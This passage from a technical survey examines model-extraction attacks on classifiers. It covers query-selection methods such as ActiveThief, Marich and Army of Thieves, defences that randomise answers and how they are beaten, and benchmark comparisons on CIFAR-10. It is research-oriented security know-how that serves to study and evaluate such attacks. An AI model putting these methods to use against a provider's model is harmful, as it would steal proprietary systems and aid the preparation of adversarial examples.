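*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested an attacker who chooses queries from a pool. The victim was a logistic regression (a linear classifier) that predicted income from 68 census features. The table gives the share of test inputs on which the victim and surrogate disagreed.

| Queries | 5 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
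| Random | 34.2% | 19.2% | 9.5% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Those the surrogate is least sure of | 36.9% | 18.5% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

With 50 queries or fewer, choosing them made little difference, but 1,000 chosen queries were almost as good as 5,000 random ones. This is much smaller than the saving on the line, and the conditions were favourable because the surrogate was also a logistic regression.

An attacker can also skip queries whose answers are already certain. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether a given set of labels settles the class of another input. It does if every linear classifier that fits the labels gives that input the same class, which linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can check quickly.

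### When choosing doesn't help

How much active learning saves depends on how quickly labels shrink the region still in doubt, which the *disagreement coefficient* $\theta$ measures. For a given $r$, the definition considers all classifiers in the family that differ from the victim on at most a share $r$ of inputs. The region in doubt is the set of inputs on which at least one of them differs from the victim. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this region's share of inputs to $r$, over all $r \ge \varepsilon$. In the brightness example, these classifiers have thresholds within $r$ of the true one, so the region has width $2r$ and $\theta$ is 2.

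Gaikwad gives the number of labels needed as about $d\,\theta\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The coefficient $\theta$ can be as high as $1/\varepsilon$, in which case active learning loses its advantage.

Suppose the classifier instead flags photographs taken at dusk, whose brightness lies in an unknown band 0.01 wide. Every answer is "not dusk" until a query lands in the band, so the attacker can't find it by binary search. Finding it can take about 100 queries, however the attacker chooses them.

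Jagielski and colleagues constructed small neural networks with the same property. A network with one hidden layer of nine units can output zero everywhere except on about one in 17 million possible inputs, if each feature has 256 possible values. Copying it exactly takes on the order of 17 million queries in the worst case. Functionally equivalent extraction therefore can't be guaranteed with few queries in general, but missing such a tiny region would hardly affect fidelity on natural inputs.

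### Victims that randomise their answers

A provider could try to stop these attacks by giving some wrong answers. Suppose the victim flips each label with a fixed probability $\rho$ below one half, independently each time. The attacker can repeat every query and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this multiplies the number of queries by at most

$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta},$$

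where $q$ is the number needed without noise and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure. With $\rho=0.4$, $q=900$ and $\delta=0.05$, the factor is nearly 2,000. An algorithm designed for noisy labels was far cheaper. It copied the 64-feature classifier to the same precision with 36,546 queries, or $3.65, when 40% of the answers were wrong. Few customers would pay for a classifier that unreliable.

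Randomising only near the boundary is more effective. In one such defence, the victim answers each query with a linear classifier drawn at random from a set of accurate ones. These classifiers agree on most inputs but disagree on those close to the boundary, which an active learner prefers to query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the answers to these queries were wrong about half the time, so both majority voting and their active learning attacks failed.

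A simpler attack still worked. The attacker sends inputs $x_i$ in random directions, receives labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and computes

$$v=\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \hat w = v/\lVert v\rVert .$$

On average, each term $y_i x_i$ points towards the victim's weight vector, and summing the terms averages out the noise. Reaching an error of 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries, and reaching 0.001 took about 10 million, which would cost $1,000. The defence made precise copies expensive but didn't prevent extraction. It would also give little protection against random in-distribution queries if most natural inputs are far from the boundary.

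### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, such as whether a person is over 40. For trees with yes-or-no features, an attack exists whose number of queries is provably polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and $1/\varepsilon$. This guarantee is weaker than the logarithmic one for linear classifiers, and the attack relies on constructed inputs.

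Chandrasekaran and colleagues used importance-weighted active learning in their experiments. For each new input, the attacker compares the best tree so far with the best alternative that classifies this input differently. If the two fit the earlier answers about equally well, the attacker queries the input. Otherwise the attacker queries it only with some probability, and gives the answer more weight to make up for similar inputs it skipped.

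The table compares this attack with the one by Tramèr and colleagues, which also needs the victim to reveal which leaf of the tree each input reaches.

| Dataset | Queries, with leaf information | Queries, labels only | Victim's accuracy | Accuracy of label-only copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Steak preferences | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |
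| Iris flowers | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Happiness survey | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |

Labels alone are enough to copy a tree, but the results don't show that active learning saves queries, because there is no comparison with random ones. The attack on the income classifier used about five times as many queries as there are people in the Adult dataset. An attacker using only natural data could not have made that many different queries.

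### Why the saving may not carry over to deep networks

Bisection works because the attacker knows that the boundary is a single point, so each answer rules out half of the possibilities. Nobody has a comparably simple description of the possible boundaries of a deep network. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that the effect of a query on the set of possible networks is very complicated to analyse. Having more than two classes also means more boundaries to find, up to 45 for ten classes. Gaikwad leaves open whether the two-class results extend to more classes.

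The formulas are also little help in predicting how many queries are needed in practice. For general families, $d$ is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Large image networks can memorise arbitrary labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so $d$ is at least 50,000 and the bound $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ exceeds the size of the pool. Yet surrogates learn CIFAR-10 well from a few thousand answers or fewer.

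The logarithmic bound also assumes that the surrogate's family contains an exact copy of the victim. If the best possible surrogate still disagrees with the victim on a share $\nu$ of inputs, getting within $\varepsilon$ of that best surrogate can require on the order of $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries. Halving $\varepsilon$ then quadruples the number of queries instead of adding a few.

Retraining is another obstacle. After each answer, bisection only has to update one interval, while an attacker training a network has to retrain it to choose the next query well. At five minutes per training run, 1,000 queries would take three and a half days. Attackers therefore send queries in batches, which loses some of the benefit. On the line, two batches of ten evenly spaced queries narrow the interval about as much as seven single queries. If the attacker fills each batch with the photographs closest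 to the current best guess, the ten answers are nearly identical and may reveal little more than one would.

The pool can also run out of useful examples. Each bisection halves the number of photographs in the remaining interval, so the pool must double for every extra useful query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that common pool-based methods have guarantees only if the pool grows exponentially in this way. When no photograph lies near a stretch of boundary, the attacker can't locate it precisely. This imprecision matters little to a thief, because few natural inputs fall there, but could matter to someone preparing adversarial examples, which often lie close to the boundary.

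These are reasons to doubt that the logarithmic saving will appear, but they don't rule out a smaller saving. Experiments are needed to determine whether selection rules for deep networks achieve one.

### A hardness result for random networks

Jagielski and colleagues cite a less favorable theorem from *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019). It covers networks with entirely random weights and units that output only $+1$ or $-1$. For a large class of learning methods, the effort needed to predict such a network's output noticeably better than chance grows exponentially with its depth.

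The proof follows two inputs through the network. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. After one random layer, its expected value is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin c .$$

Applying this formula repeatedly to a starting value of 0.9 gives about 0.71, 0.51 and 0.34 after one, two and three layers, and 0.09 after six. Similar inputs soon look unrelated, so the label of one is almost no help in predicting the label of the other.

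The theorem covers *statistical query* algorithms, which use averages over the input distribution, known to within some tolerance, rather than individual examples. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, is one because each step follows an average over many examples.

Das and colleagues also trained surrogates on 10 million labelled examples from random networks of 2 to 20 layers. The surrogates did very well on shallow networks and no better than chance on deep ones. The same was true of networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, for which they conjectured their theorem but could not prove it. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) later extended the hardness result to a broader range of units.

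None of this shows that trained networks are hard to copy. A provider's classifier was itself trained by gradient descent on a limited number of labelled examples, so most of its behaviour on natural inputs must be learnable in the same way. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 queries were enough for 94% fidelity. The victim's mistakes could be harder to learn than its correct answers, but a theorem about random weights doesn't settle whether they are.

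The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that aren't statistical query algorithms. Jagielski and colleagues devised one such attack, which recovers the weights of a network with one hidden layer by comparing its exact outputs at carefully chosen points. The theorem assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, so it doesn't directly limit an attacker who picks each input based on earlier answers.

### Comparison with an attacker who already knows the model

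Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, compare the number of queries an adaptive attacker needs with the minimum for someone who already knows the model and only has to prove that a copy is exact. The worst-case ratio of the first number to the second, called the *competitive ratio*, measures how many times more queries an attacker may need because they don't know the model in advance.

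Their analysis covers decision trees and combinations of trees, such as random forests and boosted trees. It favours the attacker by assuming that the victim model accepts any input and also returns a *counterfactual*, the nearest input with a different label. The attacker queries the centre of the input space, splits the space at the boundary revealed by the counterfactual, and repeats this in each part until no part contains a boundary.

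With $n$ dividing values spread evenly over $m$ features, the attack needs up to $2(1+n/m)^m-1$ queries, compared with $2n+1$ for an attacker who knows the model. That is 71 queries against 21 for ten values over two features, and 322,101 against 101 for 50 values over five features. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that repeatedly divides the space in this way can have a better worst-case ratio between these two counts. But in their experiments, the attack needed far fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' attack on trees.

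Linear classifiers are much easier to copy under the same assumptions. Otto and colleagues show that one counterfactual can reveal the whole model if nearness means straight-line distance. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the counterfactual gives both a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction. If distance is instead the sum of the changes in each feature, the attacker needs one more counterfactual than there are features, or 65 for the digit classifier that took 900 queries to copy with labels alone.

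In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe both studies as part of a line of research that followed the work of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. Neither study gives a comparable bound for deep networks, or for an attacker who can send only natural inputs and receives only labels.

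## Does choosing the queries help against deep networks?

Choosing the queries helps against deep networks, but far less than bisection helps on a line. In most experiments it raises fidelity by a few percentage points over random queries, and the gain is often smaller when the surrogate starts from a good pretrained model.

### ActiveThief

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, adapted active learning to the extraction of deep networks. Their attacker works in rounds:

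1. **Seed.** Draw a small random set of inputs from the pool.
2. **Query.** Send them to the victim and record the hard labels.
3. **Train.** Train the surrogate from scratch on all the answers so far.
4. **Score.** Run the surrogate on every input left in the pool and record its probabilities. This step needs no queries.
5. **Choose.** Apply a selection rule to those probabilities to pick the next batch, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

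The attacker uses 10% of the query budget for the seed, 20% for a validation set and the rest in ten batches. With 10,000 queries, that means 1,000 for the seed, 2,000 for validation and 700 for each batch.

Pal and colleagues compared four rules for step 5. The *entropy* rule picks the inputs on which the surrogate is least certain, measured by

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_s(x)_k \log p_s(x)_k .$$

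*K-center* looks for variety instead. It treats the inputs that already have answers as centres and picks the input whose probabilities are furthest from those of its nearest centre:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\,\min_{c}\,\big\|p_s(x)-p_s(c)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The chosen input then becomes a centre too, and the search repeats until the batch is full.

The third rule uses DeepFool, an algorithm for making adversarial examples, to find inputs close to the surrogate's decision boundary. DeepFool treats the surrogate as locally linear. If $z_k$ is the surrogate's raw score for class $k$ and $t$ is its top class, the distance from $x$ to the boundary with class $j$ is about

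$$\frac{z_t(x)-z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_t(x)-\nabla z_j(x)\|_2} .$$

DeepFool moves an input towards the surrogate's nearest decision boundary, repeating the calculation until the surrogate's predicted label changes. The attacker picks the inputs that needed the smallest total change. The attacker uses the altered images only to measure distance and sends the originals to the victim, so the queries are still natural images.

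The fourth rule combines the two approaches, because inputs near the boundary can be near-duplicates of each other and varied inputs can be uninformative. It uses DeepFool to shortlist a number of inputs equal to the total query budget, then uses K-center to choose the batch from that shortlist.

### Three photographs, three choices

Suppose the surrogate has scored three road photographs for the classes stop, yield and speed limit. The attacker has one answered photograph, with probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), which serves as the only centre.

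| Photograph | Probabilities | Entropy | Gap between top two | Squared distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.69 | **0.00** | 0.095 |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | **1.09** | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.85 | **0.380** |

The entropy rule picks B, because the surrogate gives all three signs a substantial probability. *Margin sampling*, which selects the photograph with the smallest gap between the top two classes, picks A. So does the DeepFool rule, since a photograph with an exact tie is already on the boundary. K-center picks C, although the surrogate gives its top class a probability of 90%. That query is wasted if the surrogate is right, but it could expose a confident mistake that the other rules would miss.

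### How much ActiveThief gained over random queries

The victims included classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The query pool was 100,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs, with another 20,000 for validation, so the queries were natural images but not in-distribution. Each surrogate had the same architecture as its victim. The table gives fidelity.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, 10,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 20,000 | CIFAR-10, 30,000 | GTSRB, 10,000 | GTSRB, 20,000 | GTSRB, 30,000 |
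|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.75% | 71.38% | 76.82% | 67.72% | 79.49% | 83.84% |
| Entropy | 63.36% | 72.99% | 76.75% | 67.30% | 80.07% | 85.49% |
| K-center | 64.20% | 72.97% | 78.26% | 70.89% | 83.59% | 85.93% |
| DeepFool | 62.49% | 71.52% | 77.00% | 72.71% | 83.43% | 83.98% |
| DeepFool, then K-center | 61.52% | 73.47% | 78.36% | 70.79% | 84.29% | 86.71% |

On CIFAR-10, the best rule beat random queries by 0.45 points with 10,000 queries and by 1.54 points with 30,000. On GTSRB, the gains were 4.99 and 2.87 points. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of active learning, because the best rule differed between settings and an attacker has to pick one in advance. Averaged over the five budgets that Pal and colleagues tested, K-center gained 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on GTSRB, while the entropy rule gained almost nothing on either.

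Chance also affects the results. When Pal and colleagues copied a classifier of film reviews using random Wikipedia text, fidelity was 78.79% with 15,000 queries and 74.70% with 20,000. More data shouldn't make a surrogate worse, so a difference of a point or two between selection rules is weak evidence on its own that one rule is better.

*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, recommends comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach the same fidelity. By that measure, the combined rule saved about a third of the queries on GTSRB, since 20,000 chosen queries did slightly better than 30,000 random ones. On CIFAR-10, 20,000 chosen queries did as well as 22,000 to 23,000 random ones.

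The previous section gave large batches as one reason active learning might not help much on deep networks. Pal and colleagues tested this by using smaller batches, splitting the same budget of 10,000 queries over 20 rounds instead of 10. Fidelity rose by 0.94 points on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Large batches therefore don't explain the small gains on those last two datasets, at least at this scale.

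The form of the victim's answers mattered much more than the choice of queries. With 10,000 queries, returning probabilities instead of hard labels raised fidelity from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on GTSRB. Both fidelities were higher than those from 30,000 random queries with hard labels. An attacker with in-distribution queries may gain less from probabilities, as in Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 attack. The victim is probably more certain about those queries than about an ImageNet photograph that fits none of its classes, so its probabilities would add less to the label.

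Choosing queries near the boundary did not consistently help in preparing adversarial examples. Pal and colleagues altered test images to fool each surrogate and counted how many also fooled the victim. On MNIST, the DeepFool rule raised the success rate from 49.8% to 59.6%. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate trained on random queries did best, at 85.8%, and on GTSRB the rules were within half a point of random.

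### Marich

Pal and colleagues took their rules from existing work on active learning. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, instead started from a definition of a good copy and derived a rule from it. They wanted the surrogate's predictions to have the same distribution as the victim's, which is stricter than agreeing on the top class. Their analysis leads to a quantity for the attacker to maximise over the queries $Q$:

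$$F = H\big(s(Q)\big) - \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell\big(v(Q),s(Q)\big)\big] .$$

The first term is the entropy of the surrogate's predictions, and $\ell$ is the loss between the victim's answer and the surrogate's. In each round, the attack approximates this with three filters:

1. **Uncertainty.** Keep the $B$ inputs with the highest entropy.
2. **Variety.** For each one, calculate how small changes to the input would change its entropy. Group the inputs by these gradients into as many clusters as there are classes, and keep the 80% closest to the cluster centres.
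3. **Disagreement.** Find the answered inputs on which the surrogate still does worst, and keep the 80% of candidates that most resemble them.

If $B$ is 750, the second filter leaves 600 inputs and the third leaves 480, which the attacker sends to the victim. The third filter has to select inputs by resemblance because the attacker can't know whether the two models disagree on an input without querying the victim on it.

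Karmakar and Basu used hard labels and pools that differed from the victim's training data. The table gives the surrogate's average accuracy. The "best standard rule" is the best of K-center, entropy, margin sampling and least-confidence sampling, which picks the inputs whose most likely class has the lowest probability.

| Victim's task | Pool | Surrogate | Queries | Random | Best standard rule | Marich |
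|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Handwritten letters | Logistic regression | 1,863 | 46.9% | 52.6% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Small convolutional network | 8,429 | 40.7% | 42.1% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 8,429 | 70.5% | 70.7% | 71.7% |
| News topics | Other news articles | BERT | 474 | 76.3% | 79.3% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, Marich beat random queries by 15 points with the small network and by about one point with the pretrained ResNet-18. The random runs with the ResNet-18 had a standard deviation of two points, so the one-point lead is weak evidence of any benefit. Switching from the small network to the ResNet-18 added 30 points with random queries, twice Marich's largest gain on this task. The two surrogates differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so pretraining may not account for all of the change.

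The small network may also be a weak baseline. It reached only 40.7% accuracy with random queries, while Pal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 63.75% fidelity with 10,000 random ImageNet queries. The two studies used different victims and networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Karmakar and Basu trained their network for only eight passes through the data in each round, while Pal and colleagues allowed up to 1,000. *SoK* warns that claims about query efficiency depend on how strong the baseline is.

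The news result is more favourable to active learning. BERT is pretrained, and news articles from another source are fairly close to the victim's data, yet Marich still led by nine points. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 17 points for random queries and six for Marich. With only 474 queries, some random selections probably produced poor surrogates, and careful selection may help mainly by making such failures rarer.

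### The cold start

Every rule above depends on the surrogate's predictions, which are least reliable at the beginning. An attacker with a small budget therefore has to choose most queries using a poor surrogate, which is known as the *cold-start problem*.

If the traffic-sign attacker follows ActiveThief's proportions, 100 of the 1,000 uploads go to the seed. If the victim recognises 43 equally common signs, a random seed of 100 photographs will miss about four of them. The surrogate may confidently mistake those four for other signs, in which case the entropy rule won't pick them. Karmakar and Basu cite a similar warning from 1994 by Lewis and Gale, who proposed the entropy rule's forerunner for text. Without a good initial classifier, a learner may sample for a long time before it finds an example of a rare class. Karmakar and Basu connect this to their own results with the entropy rule,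 which often varied widely between runs.

Oliynyk and colleagues tested a slightly modified version of ActiveThief's combined rule at several query budgets. They attacked the three CIFAR-10 victims described earlier, using a pretrained ResNet-18 surrogate and a pool of synthetic images. The table gives the change in fidelity, in percentage points, compared with random queries.

| Queries | SimpleNet victim | ResNet-34 victim, from scratch | ResNet-34 victim, pretrained |
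|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.77 | +1.92 | +1.08 |
| 5,000 | −0.16 | +3.14 | −2.15 |
| 10,000 | +3.28 | +5.15 | +4.98 |
| 20,000 | +1.23 | +2.60 | +4.46 |

With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, the rule helped in three cases and hurt in three. With 10,000 or more, it always helped. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that the seed was too small at the lower budgets for the surrogate to learn which images were valuable. Gaikwad's attack on a linear classifier similarly showed no clear benefit from choosing queries until the attacker had sent more than 50.

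### Army of Thieves

One possible remedy is to use several surrogates. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal and colleagues argue that a single surrogate picks poor queries in the early rounds, and that their group of five different networks should pick fewer poor ones. After a random first batch, the attacker picks the inputs on which the group is least certain, using one of two measures.

*Consensus entropy* is the entropy of the five networks' average probabilities. *Label disagreement* is the entropy of their votes only. It is zero if all five votes are the same, 0.50 if four networks vote "stop" and one votes "yield", and 1.61 if each votes for a different sign. If all five networks give photograph B's probabilities, consensus entropy is high, but label disagreement is zero because every network votes "stop".

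The attacker set aside 3,000 of the 30,000 ImageNet queries for validation and sent the rest in ten batches of 2,700. The table compares the group's fidelity with that of a single ResNet-34 trained on random queries. It also gives the best fidelity the group's own ResNet-34 achieved.

| Victim's task | Random, single ResNet-34 | Group, consensus entropy | Group, label disagreement | ResNet-34 from the group |
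|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.9% | 83.0% | 83.8% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.8% | 49.9% | 48.0% | 44.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 61.2% | 64.9% | 66.1% | 61.9% |
| Birds, 200 species | 36.9% | 41.7% | 36.5% | 39.2% |

With consensus entropy, the group beat the random baseline by four to seven points. But Jindal and colleagues changed the surrogate as well as the queries, and they report no results for a group trained on random queries. The fairest available comparison is between the two ResNet-34s, where training on the group's chosen queries lowered fidelity by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.8 to 2.3 points on the other tasks. Most of the group's lead therefore seems to come from combining networks, some of them stronger than a ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, an EfficientNet in the group reached 87.1% fidelity by itself, more than the whole group did.

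In the same experiments, with a ResNet-34 surrogate, ActiveThief's entropy rule did worse than random queries on all four tasks, by up to five points. Its k-center rule was within about one point of random on each.

Selection may matter more when there are many classes. When Jindal and colleagues added K-center to their method, accuracy rose by at least 5 points on Caltech-256 and at least 6.5 on birds, but changed by about a point or less on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With 200 or more classes, a batch of uncertain images can easily miss many classes, and K-center would tend to spread the queries more widely.

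### What happens in ordinary active learning

The same question arises outside model extraction, when people supply the labels. Researchers in that setting have repeatedly found that choosing which examples to label helps less when the rest of the training is done well.

*Data augmentation*, training on randomly altered copies of the labelled images, reduces the benefit of choosing examples. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (2019) reports that every selection method tested on CIFAR-10 clearly beat random choice without augmentation. With augmentation, all the methods did much better, and about equally well. Semi-supervised learning can have a stronger effect. In *On the Marginal Benefit of Active Learning* (2020), the benefit of choosing examples almost disappeared when the researchers trained with FixMatch, which they attribute to its heavy distortions of the images. A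 network trained to give the same answer for many versions of an image already learns much of what a label for a similar image would teach it.

Choosing queries at random can also work very well if training makes use of unlabelled data. *Rethinking deep active learning* (2019) combined randomly chosen labelled examples with unsupervised pretraining and semi-supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, with 100 labels per round, this raised accuracy by about 15 points. On SVHN, labelling 300 randomly chosen examples gave nearly the accuracy of training on the fully labelled dataset.

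Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, compared the size of these effects. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of scene photographs, adding 500 labels per round and repeating each experiment 20 times. Active learning alone improved accuracy, averaged over all rounds, by 1% to 4% over random choice, while augmentation and pretraining improved it by up to 60% with examples still chosen at random.

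Three selection rules, including margin sampling, still helped slightly but consistently on top of the best augmentation and pretraining, and the three performed about equally well. Coreset, on which ActiveThief's K-center is based, did not consistently beat random selection.

This is nearly the reverse of ActiveThief's results, where K-center was one of the better rules and entropy the worst. The pools may explain the difference. In a pool of ImageNet photographs, the images a traffic-sign surrogate is least certain about may look nothing like a sign, so the victim's labels for them would be arbitrary. In an in-distribution pool, an uncertain image is more likely to be a real borderline case whose label is useful. ActiveThief also measures distance between probability vectors, whereas Coreset uses the network's internal features, so the two versions of K-center can pick different images.

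### Chosen queries from an in-distribution pool

An attacker who queries a victim with the victim's own training images gets nearly perfect labels, so results from ordinary active learning should apply closely. Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments directly test this. The victim was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and the surrogate was the pretrained ResNet-18. One query pool contained CIFAR-10 training images, and the other contained images from CINIC-10, a harder dataset with the same ten classes. The table gives the surrogate's fidelity.

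| Queries | CIFAR-10 pool, random | CIFAR-10 pool, optimised | CINIC-10 pool, random | CINIC-10 pool, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50% | 84.23% | 71.49% | 71.99% |
| 5,000 | 88.54% | 89.20% | 82.24% | 83.03% |
| 10,000 | 91.01% | 91.93% | 84.69% | 85.95% |
| 20,000 | 92.40% | 92.89% | 87.52% | 88.69% |

The optimised attacks gained between 0.5 and 1.7 points. That is probably more than active learning would gain alone, because these attacks could also use adversarially altered images, either alone or combined with active learning. Oliynyk and colleagues also tuned the seed size and number of rounds on 5,000 validation images, which they did not count towards the budget. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries could not tune the attack this way.

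The cold-start explanation fits the CINIC-10 results, where the gain was smallest with 1,000 queries, but not the CIFAR-10 results, where it was largest with 1,000. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the pretrained surrogate already agreed with the victim on more than 80% of images, so it may have been good enough to choose well from images like those the victim was trained on.

Fidelity rises slowly at these budgets, so a small gain in fidelity can save a useful share of the queries. Based on interpolation between the random results, each optimised query was equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.6 random ones, a much smaller saving than the tenfold one from pretraining at 1,000 queries.

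At Sha and colleagues' assumed price of $1 per 1,000 queries, replacing 16,000 random queries with 10,000 chosen ones would save $6, which may not cover the cost of retraining the surrogate after every batch.

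## How do the strategies compare, and do they combine?

Attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers have used from a few hundred to 20 million queries. Much of that range comes from differences in the attacker's data rather than the learning method. Few studies test more than one of the four strategies under the same conditions.

### Comparing attacks by query count

In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues listed typical query counts for the main kinds of attack. These are their figures for CIFAR-10:

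| Attack | Attacker's data | Queries | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | Task-specific | Under 10,000 | Hard labels |
| Active learning | Task-specific | 1,000–9,000 | Hard labels |
| Knockoff Nets | Other natural images | 1,000–50,000 | Scores for every class |
| Copycat CNN | Other natural images | 1,000–50,000 | Hard labels |
| Data-free extraction | Synthetic | 20 million | Scores for every class |

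The ranges show how many queries researchers sent, not how many an attack needs to reach a given accuracy. The experiments also differ in the surrogate, the form of the answers and the number of unlabelled images. MixMatch and active learning appear to need equally few queries in this table, although the surrogates they produce can differ greatly in quality.

Dziedzic and colleagues also ran most of these attacks against a single victim, a ResNet-34 with 95.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. All the surrogates started from random parameters. MixMatch reached 91.7% with 8,000 queries, while a surrogate trained only on the answers to 9,000 random in-distribution queries reached 65.7%. Knockoff Nets reached 87.8% with 30,000 images from CIFAR-100, and the data-free attack reached 87.2% with 20 million synthetic images.

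The 26-point gap between MixMatch and random queries overstates the value of unlabelled data, because the baseline was weak. Jagielski and colleagues' fully supervised surrogate reached 86.5% with fewer than half as many queries.

The same experiments suggest how much MixMatch depends on a large pool. Dziedzic and colleagues gave it only one unanswered image for each answered one, whereas Jagielski and colleagues gave it all 50,000 training images. Accuracy with the small and large pools was 70.4% and 88.0% at 250 queries, and 83.8% and 90.6% at 1,000. With the small pool, MixMatch therefore needed more than 1,000 queries to match Jagielski and colleagues' fully supervised surrogate at 4,000, which shrank the 16-fold reduction in queries to less than fourfold.

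Liang and colleagues came closest to directly comparing MixMatch and active learning, in a local test on CIFAR-10. The table gives fidelity, and each attack has its own random-query baseline.

| Queries | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for MixMatch | 50.4% | 49.5% | 72.0% | 73.9% |
| MixMatch | 58.7% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 83.2% |
| Baseline for ActiveThief | 47.9% | 48.1% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
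| ActiveThief | 52.0% | 58.6% | 74.2% | 80.5% |

MixMatch gained more than ActiveThief at every budget. The sizes of the gains are unreliable, since the two baselines differ by up to three points and one of them falls slightly when the number of queries doubles.

### The four strategies on CIFAR-10

The next table shows one result for each strategy beside the baseline, all with 4,000 or 5,000 queries. The two results from *Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, are for the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch.

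| Strategy | Study | Queries | Pool | Outside pretraining | Answers | Surrogate | Victim's accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Jagielski and colleagues | 4,000 | The victim's 50,000 training images | None | Listed as both | WideResNet-28-2 | 95.8% | 87.4% fidelity |
| Transfer learning | Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber | 5,000 | At least 45,000 of the victim's training images | ImageNet | Hard | ResNet-18 | 93.6% | 88.5% fidelity |
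| Semi-supervised (MixMatch) | Jagielski and colleagues | 4,000 | The victim's 50,000 training images | None | Listed as both | WideResNet-28-2 | 95.8% | 94.0% fidelity |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | Genç | 4,000 | 54,000 images, including the victim's training images | None | Hard | ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 91.9% accuracy |
| Active learning, added to transfer learning | Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber | 5,000 | At least 45,000 of the victim's training images | ImageNet | Hard | ResNet-18 | 93.6% | 89.2% fidelity |

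Only two pairs of rows allow a fair comparison. The baseline and MixMatch use the same victim, pool and surrogate, so the 6.6-point difference is due to MixMatch. Transfer learning with active learning and transfer learning without it also match on all three, and active learning added 0.7 points.

Comparing rows from different studies can be badly misleading. Pretraining appears to gain only about one point over Jagielski and colleagues' baseline, even with 1,000 extra queries. But in Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber's experiments, it gained more than 30 points at 1,000 queries over a much weaker surrogate trained from scratch. Jagielski and colleagues' baseline needed fewer than 4,000 queries to match that pretrained surrogate, so pretraining would save less than three quarters of the queries compared with this baseline, rather than 90% or more. This correction is rough because the studies used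 different victim models.

MixMatch probably does outperform transfer learning, since it leads by more than five points with fewer queries, and the victim models' accuracies differ by only two points. But MixMatch also trained on about 46,000 images that the victim never labeled, while the transfer attack used only the 5,000 labeled ones. An attacker with few in-distribution images couldn't reproduce MixMatch's result.

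### What a fair comparison must report

In the review *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks are comparable only if the attackers have the same knowledge. They sort attacks by four kinds of data, three kinds of answer, and whether the surrogate has the victim's architecture, giving 24 combinations. No combination contains more than 11 of the 47 papers they reviewed, and a quarter contain none.

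Pretraining should be a further criterion, but the scheme could not include it because 29 of the papers don't report whether the surrogate was pretrained. Only seven report this for the victim.

The papers also measure success differently. None of the three usual measures (accuracy, fidelity and the share of adversarial examples that transfer to the victim) appears in every paper. Across twelve papers that report transfer, the maximum allowed change to an image ranges from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger changes make transfer easier.

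Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that a study of an attack:

- state the attacker's data, the form of the answers, both architectures and any pretraining, including that of auxiliary models
- compare the attack with earlier ones that assume the same knowledge
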